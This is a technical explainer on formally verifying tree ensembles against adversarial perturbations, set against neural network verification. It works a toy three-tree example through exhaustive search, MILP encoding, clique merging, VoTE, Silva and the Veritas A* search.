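# Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles Compared with Neural Network Verification

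## Tree ensembles, neural networks and what a verifier proves

Formal verification of a machine-learning model means proving that the trained model has a stated property for every input in some region, or finding an input that breaks the property. The property might be that a small measurement error never changes a diagnosis, or that stronger shaking never lowers a predicted earthquake risk. Most of this work is on neural networks. A smaller literature covers tree ensembles, the random forests and gradient-boosted trees that practitioners often prefer for tabular data (rows and columns, such as loan applications or patient records). Tree ensembles also matter because, as *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) points out, records about individuals usually come as tables, so these models often make predictions about people.

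### Trees and sums of trees

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed number, for instance age < 40. Inputs that pass the test go left and the others go right, until they reach a leaf, which stores the tree's output for those inputs. The tests on the way to a leaf confine each feature to an interval, possibly unbounded. Together these intervals form the leaf box, which is the set of all inputs that reach that leaf. The boxes of one tree fill the input space without overlapping, and the tree's output is constant on each box.

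Single trees tend to overfit, meaning that they follow their training data so closely that they do worse on new cases. Both common remedies use many trees. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the results. Gradient boosting grows the trees one after another, each one correcting errors that the earlier trees left behind. The finished models look much alike, though, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, cover both with one formula:

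$$f(x) = p\big(t_1(x) + t_2(x) + \dots + t_B(x)\big)$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_B$ are the trees and $p$ is a step applied after summing their outputs. For a random forest, $p$ divides the sum by the number of trees. For a boosted model, $p$ either leaves the sum unchanged or turns scores into probabilities. A verifier works only on the finished function, so one tool can usually handle both kinds of model.

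The way the sum is turned into a class depends on the model. In a random forest, each leaf typically holds a probability for every class, and the forest predicts the class with the highest average. A boosted model with two classes adds up one number per tree plus a constant, and a positive total gives the "yes" class a probability above one half. With more classes, boosting keeps a separate sum for each and picks the class with the largest sum. In some ensembles, each tree votes for a class instead.

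Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, print an ensemble small enough to check by hand. It has three trees over age, height and body mass index (BMI). Let a positive sum mean "yes" and a negative sum "no":

- Tree 1 gives 3 if age < 40, and −13 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives −1 if height < 200. Otherwise it gives −14 if age < 50, and 5 if not.
- Tree 3 gives 7 if BMI < 28. Otherwise it gives −1 if height < 200, and −16 if not.

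A person aged 32 with height 175 and BMI 20 gets 3 − 1 + 7 = 9, a "yes". The same person with height 201 gets 3 − 14 + 7 = −4, a "no".

There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ways to pick one leaf from each tree, but eight of them are impossible, for example because they require an age both under 40 and at least 50. The other ten are output configurations, which are choices of one leaf from each tree that a single input can reach. The ensemble's output is constant on each configuration, so ten additions give every output the model can produce. The answer is "yes" exactly when age is below 40 and height is below 200. Checking all ten configurations is already formal verification, by exhaustion. With hundreds of trees, the list of configurations can become extremely long, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

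### What a neural network computes instead

A ReLU network, the kind that verification research treats most often, alternates two operations. It forms weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, then replaces every negative result with zero using the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max\{0, z\}$. The network therefore computes a continuous, piecewise linear function. The input space splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on each region the output is one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Conversely, as *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) notes, every continuous piecewise linear function has a ReLU network that computes it exactly.

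A tree ensemble computes a step function, which is constant on each box and jumps at the borders. In the toy ensemble, moving from just under 40 to exactly 40 drops the first tree's output by 16, however small the move. A ReLU network has no jumps, but its output varies within each region, and a border between regions can depend on many features at once, whereas a tree's border always depends on one. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the jumps as the reason why verification techniques for neural networks do not carry over directly to trees. The two fields therefore developed separate tools, even for the same verification questions.

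### Evasion attacks and robustness

That shared question is usually about evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. An attack is usually defined as successful if the model classifies the original input correctly, it gives the altered input a different class, and the two inputs lie within a set distance of each other.

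Distance here mostly means the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. All inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of a given input form a norm ball. Under this norm the ball is a box, because each feature can move by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction independently of the others. A model is locally robust at an input if it classifies that input correctly and keeps the same class throughout the ball. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes robustness from stability, which requires only that the class stay the same. A model that always gives the same answer is therefore perfectly stable, though useless.

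Instead of fixing the distance in advance, one can ask how far it stretches. The robustness radius is the largest distance within which no change alters the predicted class. Chen and colleagues define it through the smallest change that does alter it:

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

For the 32-year-old above, the smallest change that gives a "no" is an increase of 8 in age, to 40. Changing the answer through height would take an increase of 25. A BMI of 28 is also 8 away, but crossing that threshold alone only lowers the sum to 1, so the answer stays "yes". The radius is therefore 8, if one year, one centimetre and one BMI point count as the same distance.

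Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at a stated distance. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained forests to predict whether two moving vehicles would collide, and checked robustness to changes of up to 0.05 in normalised features. Their most accurate random forest, with 25 trees of depth 20, had an accuracy of 94.5% but a verified accuracy of only 29.6%. A forest of 25 trees with depth 10 had an accuracy of 90.0% and a verified accuracy of 50.3%.

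No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because some inputs lie so close to the border between two classes that a tiny change moves them across it. Researchers therefore check robustness around chosen examples, and a requirement on the whole input space (a global property) has to take another form, such as "the predicted risk never falls as the shaking gets stronger".

### Why testing is not proof

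A test set can't cover every input in a norm ball over real-valued features, because the ball contains infinitely many. Even when all features are yes-or-no, testing every input soon becomes impractical, as Ranzato and Zanella (2020) observe in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, because the number of inputs doubles with each added feature. Thirty such features allow more than a billion combinations.

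*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) shows that a model can do well on test data and still go wrong on untested inputs. Lateral spreading is the sideways sliding of ground during an earthquake. Kumar used the common software library XGBoost to train a boosted ensemble on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and the model reached 82.5% accuracy on held-out sites. Kumar then specified four requirements, for example that the model should not predict spreading where groundwater lies deeper than 5 metres, and used a solver to search for violations. The solver found a counterexample to each requirement within a second.

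One of these requirements concerns nearly flat ground, more than 2.5 kilometres from any free face (such as a river bank), under weak shaking. Only one site in the training data fits that description. An input drawn uniformly at random from Kumar's feature ranges would fit it about once in 5,000 draws, so a test set or a modest random search would reveal little about how the model behaves there. The model breaks this requirement only slightly, predicting a probability of 54% where the limit is 50%, and Kumar set the thresholds for this one dataset. But the model breaks the groundwater rule by a wider margin, giving spreading a probability of 91% at one input with groundwater at 5.65 metres.

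Attack programs search more effectively than random testing because they steer towards inputs that the model gets wrong. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust at that distance, but a failed attack proves nothing, because a different search might have succeeded. An attack gives an upper limit on $r^*$, and a verifier gives a lower one. Chen and colleagues measured how loose the attack's limit can be on boosted trees, with all features scaled to run from 0 to 1. On a breast cancer dataset, the attack's limit averaged 0.221, against a true average radius of 0.210. On a web spam dataset, the limit averaged 0.027, about 35 times the true average of 0.00076.

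Neural networks have the same problem. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to contain ten planted counterexamples each. They then ran strong attacks on the regions around these points, including one attack with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each. The attacks found nothing in 206 of the 260 regions, although every region contained a counterexample. Because the training deliberately hid the counterexamples, this rate is weak evidence of how often attacks fail on ordinary networks. But the result does show that a failed attack doesn't prove there is no counterexample, even in networks with at most 75 input values.

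### What a verifier can answer

A verifier returns one of three verdicts: the property holds, the property fails (with a counterexample), or "unknown", which includes running out of time. The scoring of the yearly contest for neural network tools suggests that the field considers a wrong answer much worse than "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong one.

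A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A method can be sound but incomplete, as in the toy ensemble. Adding up the largest leaf of each tree gives a quick upper bound on the ensemble's output, 3 + 5 + 7 = 15. No input can score higher, so any conclusion drawn from this bound is sound. But the bound can't be used to prove that the sum never exceeds 12, even though the real maximum is 9. It combines a leaf for people under 40 with a leaf for people of at least 50, so the method has to return "unknown". Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani use this shortcut as a first pass and do a full search of the leaf combinations only when it fails.

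Anytime bounds are a compromise between the quick limit and the full search. They are upper and lower limits on the answer that are valid whenever the search stops and that tighten as it runs. In the example, the upper limit is 15 before the search begins, and any input one tries gives a lower limit, such as −4 for the 201-centimetre person. As the search continues, the two limits move closer until they meet at 9. A user who only needs to know whether the sum can exceed 12 can stop as soon as the upper limit drops below 12. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a tool that works this way.

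All of these are properties of an algorithm, and the program that implements it can still have bugs. Zhou and colleagues found that two leading neural network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported robustness as proven in regions that contained a planted counterexample. Both relied on shared code that wrongly assumed two settings of a network layer to be equal. The code's developers have since fixed it. Floating-point rounding can also make the program's calculations differ from the exact arithmetic assumed in the proof.

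### The techniques and the groups behind the tools

Three general techniques recur in this literature. One is the satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. In Kumar's example, given $x_1 + x_2 > 10$ and $x_1 < 0$, the solver might return $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 12$. To verify a model, one gives the solver the model together with the *negation* of the property. If the solver proves that no values satisfy both, the model has the property.

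Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) maximizes or minimizes a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. It can compute the exact robustness radius of a tree ensemble by using zero-or-one variables to record which branches an input takes, but it is often slow.

Abstract interpretation, which programmers have used for decades to analyse software, runs the model on a description of a whole set of inputs and tracks every possible output. The description may include values that can't occur, so the method may be incomplete, failing to prove some properties that are true, but it remains sound.

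Four research groups account for much of the work on trees. Devos, Meert and Davis built Veritas in the DTAI group at KU Leuven in Belgium. They designed it to handle many kinds of question by posing each as an optimisation problem, in which it searches for inputs that satisfy given constraints and maximise the model's output or the difference between two outputs. Robustness can be checked this way, and so can whether two people who differ only in sex could get different scores.

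John Törnblom, at the aerospace company Saab, and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, at Linköping University, built VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) with safety-critical autonomous systems in mind. Francesco Ranzato and Marco Zanella in Padua wrote Silva, which uses abstract interpretation and represents sets of inputs as boxes. Boxes suit trees unusually well because a threshold test splits a box into two smaller boxes without losing information. Calzavara and colleagues in Venice instead changed the training so that it produces ensembles that are easy to verify. They started with ensembles that decide by majority vote, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* extended the idea to boosted models.

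Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also wrote that most verification research concerned neural networks, but that other models "may be more appropriate when verifiability is important". They named decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting, whose trees have a simple structure. They cautioned that a large ensemble may still be hard to verify, because the combinations of leaves multiply. People usually choose a model for its accuracy and think about verification afterwards, whereas this suggestion makes verifiability part of the choice. It remains an open question whether easier verification is a good reason to choose a tree ensemble over a neural network when a decision can affect someone's loan, diagnosis or survival.

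## Why verifying one tree is easy and verifying many is hard

Every input to a single decision tree lies in exactly one leaf box, so finding the robustness radius means finding the nearest box with a different label. Chen and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Walk down from the root and work out every leaf's box. The root's box is the whole input space, and each test narrows one interval of it.
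2. Measure the gap between the input and each box, feature by feature. The gap is zero if the value already lies in the box's interval, and otherwise it is the distance to the nearer end.
3. Take the largest gap as the distance to that box, because under the L-infinity norm all features can move at once. The smallest such distance to a leaf with another label is the radius.

As a formula, with $B^i$ the box of leaf $i$, $v_i$ its label, $y_0$ the original label and $\epsilon_t$ the gap on feature $t$:

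$$r^* = \min_{i:\,v_i \neq y_0}\ \max_t\ \epsilon_t(x, B^i)$$

The second tree of the toy ensemble, taken on its own, gives −1 if height < 200. Otherwise, it gives −14 if age < 50 and 5 if not. Only the leaf with value 5 means "yes", and its box contains everyone at least 200 centimetres tall and at least 50 years old. A 32-year-old of 175 centimetres is 18 years and 25 centimetres away from that box, so the radius is 25.

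For a tree with $n$ nodes and $d$ features, this takes time proportional to $nd$. Chen and colleagues also give a version that takes time proportional to $n$ alone. Each test changes only one feature's interval, so the program can update the distance as it moves down the tree instead of recomputing it from every feature at each leaf.

### What changes when trees add up

The other two trees in the example from Devos and colleagues introduce combinations of leaves. Tree 1 gives 3 if age < 40 and −13 otherwise. Tree 3 gives 7 if BMI < 28. Otherwise, it gives −1 if height < 200 and −16 if not.

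A person aged 60, with height 180 and BMI 21, scores −13 − 1 + 7 = −7, which gives "no". A "yes" requires age < 40 and height < 200, and this person's height already qualifies, so only the age has to change. Lowering the age by exactly 20 leaves it at 40, which still gives "no", and any larger drop gives "yes". The robustness radius is therefore 20.

This is the single-tree method with output configurations in place of leaves. It works for any ensemble because the configurations divide the input space into boxes, as the leaves of one enormous tree would. But there can be too many configurations to check. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani put the number of leaf combinations at $2^{dB}$ for $B$ balanced trees of depth $d$, or about $10^{30}$ for 20 trees of depth 5. Many combinations are impossible, and the first version of VoTE relied on discarding those early. Its developers found it practical for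 up to 25 trees on data with few features.

The shortcut of adding up each tree's largest leaf allows impossible combinations, such as the leaves worth 3 and 5 that gave the toy ensemble a limit of 15. This can make a robustness check inconclusive. For example, a person aged 45 with height 215 and BMI 21 gets −13 − 14 + 7 = −20, which is a "no". To test whether this answer is robust to changes of up to 10, a verifier has to cover heights from 205 to 225, which rules out both leaves worth −1. Tree 1 can then give 3 or −13, tree 2 can give −14 or 5, and tree 3 can give 7 or −16. The largest leaves again add up to 15, so the shortcut can't exclude a "yes". The answer is actually robust, because the highest sum possible within that distance is −13 + 5 + 7 = −1. To prove this, the verifier has to check which leaves of trees 1 and 2 can occur together.

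### Both problems are NP-complete

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even deciding whether any input makes an ensemble's sum positive is NP-complete. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running the model on it. But a method that always found such an input quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

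The proof translates a hard problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause. Kantchelian and colleagues build one small tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's three variables in turn, and the clause is false on exactly one path. If there are 13 clauses, for example, the leaf on that path has value −13 and every other leaf has value 1. The sum over all trees is then 13 if every clause is true, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause is false. So the ensemble can give a positive sum exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

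The problem is hard even though these trees have only four leaves each, because many trees test overlapping sets of features. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that verification is easy under the L-infinity norm if every tree makes only one test. Each tree then depends on one feature, and each feature can move independently, so a program can find the worst value for each feature separately and add up the results. For $T$ trees this takes time of order $T \log T$. But under norms that limit the combined change across features, such as the sum of all changes, the problem is NP-complete even for one-test trees, according to *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020). Calzavara and colleagues proved a similar hardness result for large-spread ensembles, whose widely spaced thresholds are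 meant to make verification easy.

In the worst case, verifying neural networks is as hard as verifying tree ensembles, so worst-case complexity gives no reason to prefer either kind of model. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof, and showed that the problem is already NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output.

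Each candidate is still easier to check for trees than for ReLU networks. For trees, a candidate is one leaf per tree, and the verifier compares the ends of intervals to see whether the leaves' boxes overlap. For a ReLU network, a candidate specifies which ReLUs pass their input through and which output zero. In Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof, checking it means solving a linear program, which is quick in theory but much more work than comparing intervals. The number of candidates can grow exponentially in both cases, reaching $2^n$ for a network with $n$ ReLUs. Katz and colleagues add that verification can be reasonably fast in practice, because a search can often ignore many of the ReLUs.

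### Handing the problem to a MILP solver

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to compute the exact radius with mixed-integer linear programming. Their encoding has a zero-or-one variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 when the test is true. The toy ensemble needs four: $p_{40}$ and $p_{50}$ for age below 40 and below 50, $p_{200}$ for height and $p_{28}$ for BMI. Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the input reaches that leaf. Below, $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the leaves of trees 1, 2 and 3, and the subscript is the leaf's value:

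$$
\begin{aligned}
& p_{40} \le p_{50} \\
& a_{3} = p_{40} = 1 - a_{-13} \\
& b_{-1} = p_{200} = 1 - (b_{-14} + b_{5}), \qquad b_{-14} \le p_{50} \le 1 - b_{5} \\
& c_{7} = p_{28} = 1 - (c_{-1} + c_{-16}), \qquad c_{-1} \le p_{200} \le 1 - c_{-16} \\
& 3a_{3} - 13a_{-13} - b_{-1} - 14b_{-14} + 5b_{5} + 7c_{7} - c_{-1} - 16c_{-16} \ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line encodes the fact that anyone under 40 is also under 50. The next three connect each tree's leaves to its tests, and the last requires the answer to be "yes". Together they exclude the impossible total of 15. Choosing the leaf worth 3 sets $p_{40}$ to 1, which forces $p_{50}$ to 1 and the leaf worth 5 to 0.

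What remains is the distance. For the 60-year-old, getting below 50 costs 10, and getting below 40 costs another 10. Reaching a height of 200 costs 20, and reaching a BMI of 28 costs 7. The solver minimises $r$ subject to

$$10p_{50} + 10p_{40} \le r, \qquad 20(1 - p_{200}) \le r, \qquad 7(1 - p_{28}) \le r$$

and finds $r = 20$, as before.

A user can add constraints to this encoding, which is useful for tabular data. For example, if several yes-or-no columns represent one category, a single equation ensures that exactly one of them is "yes". The encoding grows in proportion to the model, but the search time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues tried the encoding on a boosted model of 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten twos from sixes and had been trained to resist attacks. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

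Letting the zero-or-one variables take fractional values turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, which still gives a valid lower limit on the radius. Chen and colleagues found that limit too loose to be much use. On a 200-tree model for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the limit averaged 0.019 when the true radius averaged 0.264. Computing it took 515 seconds per image, not much less than the 615 seconds for the exact answer.

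### Overlapping boxes as a graph

Chen and colleagues replaced the equations with a graph. The graph has a point for every leaf whose box touches the norm ball, and it connects two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In an ensemble of $K$ trees, a clique of $K$ points (a set in which every pair is connected) contains one leaf from each tree. The model is robust at that distance if no such clique has leaf values whose sum changes the class.

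The graph records only which pairs of boxes overlap, but an output configuration needs a point common to all its boxes. If every pair of boxes overlaps, such a point always exists. With a single feature, each box is an interval. Every other interval overlaps the one that starts furthest to the right, so each extends past its starting point, and values just beyond that point lie in all the intervals. With several features, the same argument gives a common value for each feature, and together these values form one input that lies in all the boxes. Under the L-infinity norm, the norm ball is itself a box, so the common point can also lie inside the ball.

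Other shapes lack this property. The three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three. The argument works for trees because each test uses a single feature.

In the tall person's graph, six of the eight leaves remain. Every pair of leaves from different trees is connected except the leaves worth 3 and 5, so the graph has six cliques, and the highest sum among them is −1.

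From this graph, Chen and colleagues derive a limit on the time that exact verification takes for $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features:

$$\min\{O(n^K),\ O((2Kn)^d)\}$$

The term $n^K$ counts the ways to pick one leaf per tree. Three trees of 64 leaves give only 262,144 combinations, but 100 such trees give about $10^{180}$. The other term can still be small if there are few features. Together, the tests cut each feature into at most about $Kn$ intervals, which splits the input space into a grid of at most about $(Kn)^d$ cells. For 100 trees and two features, the formula gives about 160 million steps, which a computer can manage. For 30 features it gives about $10^{123}$, so this limit doesn't help with most real tabular datasets.

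Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the number of trees from the exponent. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) analyses the closely related question of whether fixing some features settles the prediction whatever values the others take. This is verification over a box in which some features are fixed and the rest are unbounded. The paper's hardness result implies that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the exponent must keep growing with the number of trees. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), measured verification time rose exponentially, or as a large polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees.

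Trees have a theoretical advantage over networks when there are very few features. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that questions of this kind about ReLU networks remain NP-hard for a fixed number of input features if the number of layers can grow. Tree ensembles can be verified exactly in polynomial time when the number of features is fixed.

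### Merging trees level by level

Since listing all the cliques is usually impossible, Chen and colleagues look for only some of the contradictions between trees and stop when the bound is good enough. They divide the trees into small groups and list the overlapping combinations of leaves within each group. Each combination becomes a new leaf. Its box is the intersection of the old boxes, and its value is the sum of the old values. Adding the highest value from each group gives a new upper limit on the output. The new leaves also have boxes, so the program can group and merge them again.

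Merging trees 1 and 2 is enough to verify the tall person's "no". The overlapping pairs of leaves are worth 3 − 14 = −11, −13 − 14 = −27 and −13 + 5 = −8. Adding the highest pair to the highest leaf of tree 3 gives a limit of −8 + 7 = −1, which is below zero, so the "no" is robust to changes of 10.

Merging more trees never loosens the bound, and the bound is exact once all the trees are in one group. Reaching that stage can take exponential time, but a user can stop at any level and still have a valid bound. To estimate a radius, the program repeats the check at ten distances, halving the range each time.

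This method was a large advance in 2019. On the 200-tree MNIST model that Chen and colleagues had trained for robustness, it gave a verified accuracy of 78% when each pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for MILP, and its average lower bound on the radius was 96% of the exact value. It obtained these bounds from groups of only four trees. The bounds were looser on other data, and for a standard model of web spam the lower bound was only 66% of the exact radius.

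### Splitting the region instead

VoTE and Silva start from the region of inputs and divide it only where they have to. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, describe VoTE's procedure as a loop:

1. Bound the ensemble's output over the current region.
2. Check whether these bounds prove the property or prove a violation.
3. If they do neither, pick a tree, split the region along the boundaries of that tree's leaf boxes, and repeat the procedure on each piece.

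For the tall person, the region covers ages 35 to 55, heights 205 to 225 and BMIs 11 to 31. The output lies between −43 and 15, which is inconclusive. Splitting on tree 1 separates people under 40 from the rest. For those under 40, tree 1 gives 3 and tree 2 can give only −14, so the total is at most 3 − 14 + 7 = −4. For those 40 and over, it is at most −13 + 5 + 7 = −1. Both pieces pass, so the loop doesn't need to split on trees 2 and 3.

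If the bounds remain inconclusive, VoTE keeps splitting until every tree has only one reachable leaf, which makes the output exact. The procedure is therefore complete as well as sound, although it may take exponential time. It needs little memory because it finishes one piece before starting the next and never goes more levels deep than there are trees.

Silva refines the region in much the same way but keeps a list of all its current pieces, which probably explains why it used about 51 gigabytes of memory on one forest of 75 trees, while VoTE used 68 megabytes. For each piece, Silva computes a range of scores for every class and drops any class that another always beats. For example, if one class scores between 5 and 7 and another between 1 and 4, the second can't be the prediction anywhere in that piece. If Silva drops the originally predicted class, every point in the piece is a counterexample,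 and Silva returns the piece as a box.

Ranzato and Zanella proved that Silva is complete if its description of a region captures every test exactly, as boxes do for single-feature tests. For trees that test the sum or difference of two features, they suggest octagons.

The order of the splits affects how much work is left. If VoTE had started with tree 3 in the tall person's case, the piece with BMI below 28 would still have had an upper limit of 15, and VoTE would still have had to find the contradiction between trees 1 and 2. VoTE takes the trees in the order the model file lists them. Silva first examines the pieces that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, and Veritas uses a form of A* search to choose which combination of leaves to extend next.

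## How Veritas searches a tree ensemble

Before Veritas, the Leuven group passed its questions to a general-purpose solver. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, wanted one program that could answer any question a user can write as a logical formula, since most existing tools handled only one kind of question. Their program, treeck, translates the ensemble into a formula and gives it to the SMT solver Z3 together with the question. Each test in a tree becomes a choice between two branches. For the second tree of the toy ensemble, with $W_2$ as the tree's output, the formula is:

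$$(\text{height} < 200 \wedge W_2 = -1) \vee \big(\text{height} \ge 200 \wedge [(\text{age} < 50 \wedge W_2 = -14) \vee (\text{age} \ge 50 \wedge W_2 = 5)]\big)$$

A last equation sets the ensemble's output to the sum of the trees' outputs. Giving Z3 the whole formula at once was often too slow, so treeck works in a loop:

1. Remove every branch that contradicts the question. If the question is about people over 60, for example, no one can reach a leaf for people under 40.
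2. Run the solver on the remaining formula with a time limit.
3. If time runs out, cut the input space in two at one of the ensemble's own thresholds and repeat the loop on each half. The program picks the threshold that makes the most leaves unreachable.

The answer for the whole space is "yes" if it is "yes" for either half, and "no" if it is "no" for both. The halves are independent, so different machines can work on them. According to the program's documentation in the *treeck* repository on GitHub, users who stop a run early still get the results for the parts already solved.

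Devos and colleagues tested this on a 50-tree model of handwritten digits. They asked whether changing each pixel by less than 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, could turn a given digit into another chosen digit. Whenever the answer was no, treeck proved it, while Chen's merging method failed to in 5.7% of cases. The formula could also include conditions that the merging method leaves out, such as a limit on the total change across all pixels. But each digit question took 10 to 45 seconds.

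Other questions went unanswered. One concerned a 30-tree model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Devos and colleagues looked for two people who differ only in sex, one with a predicted probability of at least $p$ of earning less than that and the other with a probability of at most $1-p$. For $p$ up to 0.8, treeck found such pairs fairly easily, and above 0.85 it proved that none exist. Between those values, it hadn't finished after 20 minutes. An unfinished run gives no estimate of how far apart the two predictions can get. Devos and colleagues later wrote that SMT solvers also tend to be much slower than MILP solvers on tree ensembles.

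### Many questions as one maximum

Veritas replaces the yes-or-no question with a search for the largest possible value. Devos and colleagues write the general problem with two models, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and two inputs:

$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\ T_2(x_2) - T_1(x_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x_1, x_2)$$

$C$ stands for the constraints on the inputs. Many questions involve only one model, and then $T_1$ is a dummy that always outputs zero. To check whether a "no" is robust, for example, Veritas maximises the output over the norm ball. If the maximum is below zero, no input in the ball gets a "yes". Making $T_2$ the dummy instead gives the smallest output.

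Questions about unequal treatment use the same model twice, on two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the toy ensemble, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are constrained to have the same age and BMI, height alone can change the score by up to 28 points. For example, a 32-year-old with a BMI of 30 scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 at 199 centimetres, which is a "yes", but 3 − 14 − 16 = −27 at 200 centimetres.

### Building a configuration one tree at a time

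For a single model, Veritas starts with no leaves chosen and adds one leaf per tree, in order. Each search state is a partial output configuration, meaning one leaf from each of the first few trees. Veritas only creates states in which the leaves' boxes all overlap, which rules out impossible combinations early. A state with a leaf from every tree is a full output configuration.

Each state $s$ gets a score $f(s) = g(s) + h(s)$. The first part, $g$, adds up the values of the leaves chosen so far. The second part, $h$, is an optimistic estimate of what the remaining trees can add:

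$$h(s) = \sum_{\text{remaining trees } m}\ \max\{\text{value of leaf } l \text{ in tree } m \;:\; \text{box}(l) \cap \text{box}(s) \neq \emptyset\}$$

To compute its estimate, Veritas takes the highest-valued leaf from each remaining tree that is compatible with the leaves already chosen. It doesn't check whether these highest-valued leaves are compatible with each other, so the estimate is quick to compute but sometimes too high.

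Veritas keeps a list of open states, which it has created but not yet extended. It repeatedly removes the highest-scoring state from the list and adds all of that state's possible extensions. This is the A* algorithm, a standard method best known for finding shortest routes.

In the toy ensemble, tree 1 gives 3 if age < 40 and −13 otherwise. Tree 3 gives 7 if BMI < 28, and otherwise −1 if height < 200 and −16 if not. The search for the highest output starts with the empty state, whose score is 0 + (3 + 5 + 7) = 15, and then runs as follows:

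| State extended | New states, with $g + h$ | Best open score |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | [3]: 3 + 6 = 9; [−13]: −13 + 12 = −1 | 9 |
| [3] | [3, −1]: 2 + 7 = 9; [3, −14]: −11 + 7 = −4 | 9 |
| [3, −1] | [3, −1, 7]: 9 + 0 = 9; [3, −1, −1]: 1 + 0 = 1 | 9 |

The state [3, −1, 7] is now at the top of the list and has a leaf from every tree, so the search ends. The maximum is 9, for people under 40 who are shorter than 200 centimetres and have a BMI below 28.

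The score falls from 15 to 9 in the first step because the leaf with value 3 rules out the leaf with value 5. Veritas created seven of the 18 states in the full search space. It never extended [−13], whose score of −1 shows that no one aged 40 or over can get a "yes".

### Why the best open score is always a valid limit

The estimate $h$ never underestimates what a state can still gain. To complete a state, Veritas must choose one leaf from each remaining tree whose box overlaps the state's box. For each of these trees, $h$ uses the largest value among the overlapping leaves, so no completion can add more than $h$. Devos and colleagues prove that a state's score also can't rise when Veritas extends it, because each new leaf shrinks the box, which can only reduce the choice of leaves in the other trees.

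Throughout the search, the highest score on the open list is an upper limit on the output of every full configuration that Veritas hasn't reached yet. Each of these configurations is a completion of some state on the list, so its output is at most that state's score. When a full configuration reaches the top of the list, its $h$ is zero, so its score is the model's actual output. No other state on the list can lead to a higher output, so this output is the maximum.

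For two inputs, a state holds two lists of leaves, which Veritas extends in turn. It estimates the largest value that the remaining trees can add for $x_2$ and subtracts the smallest value they can add for $x_1$. In the question about height, the first estimate is 15 − (−43) = 58, and the search must lower it to 28.

### Finding concrete inputs early

With hundreds of trees, plain A* can run for a long time without completing a single configuration. States with few leaves have optimistic scores because the contributions of most trees are still estimates. Suppose one state has $g = 10$ and $h = 90$, while another, nearly complete, has $g = 85$ and $h = 10$. A* extends the first because its total is 100 and the other's is 95, although that total will probably fall a lot as leaves are added.

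To get full configurations sooner, Devos and colleagues borrow a variant called Anytime Repairing A*, which gives the estimate less weight:

$$f(s) = g(s) + \epsilon\, h(s), \qquad 0 < \epsilon \le 1$$

With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the scores become 55 and 90, so the search continues with the nearly complete state. The first configuration it completes may not be the best, but it contains real inputs, and the output for any of them is a lower bound on the maximum. Each time Veritas finds a solution, it can raise $\epsilon$ and continue from the same open list.

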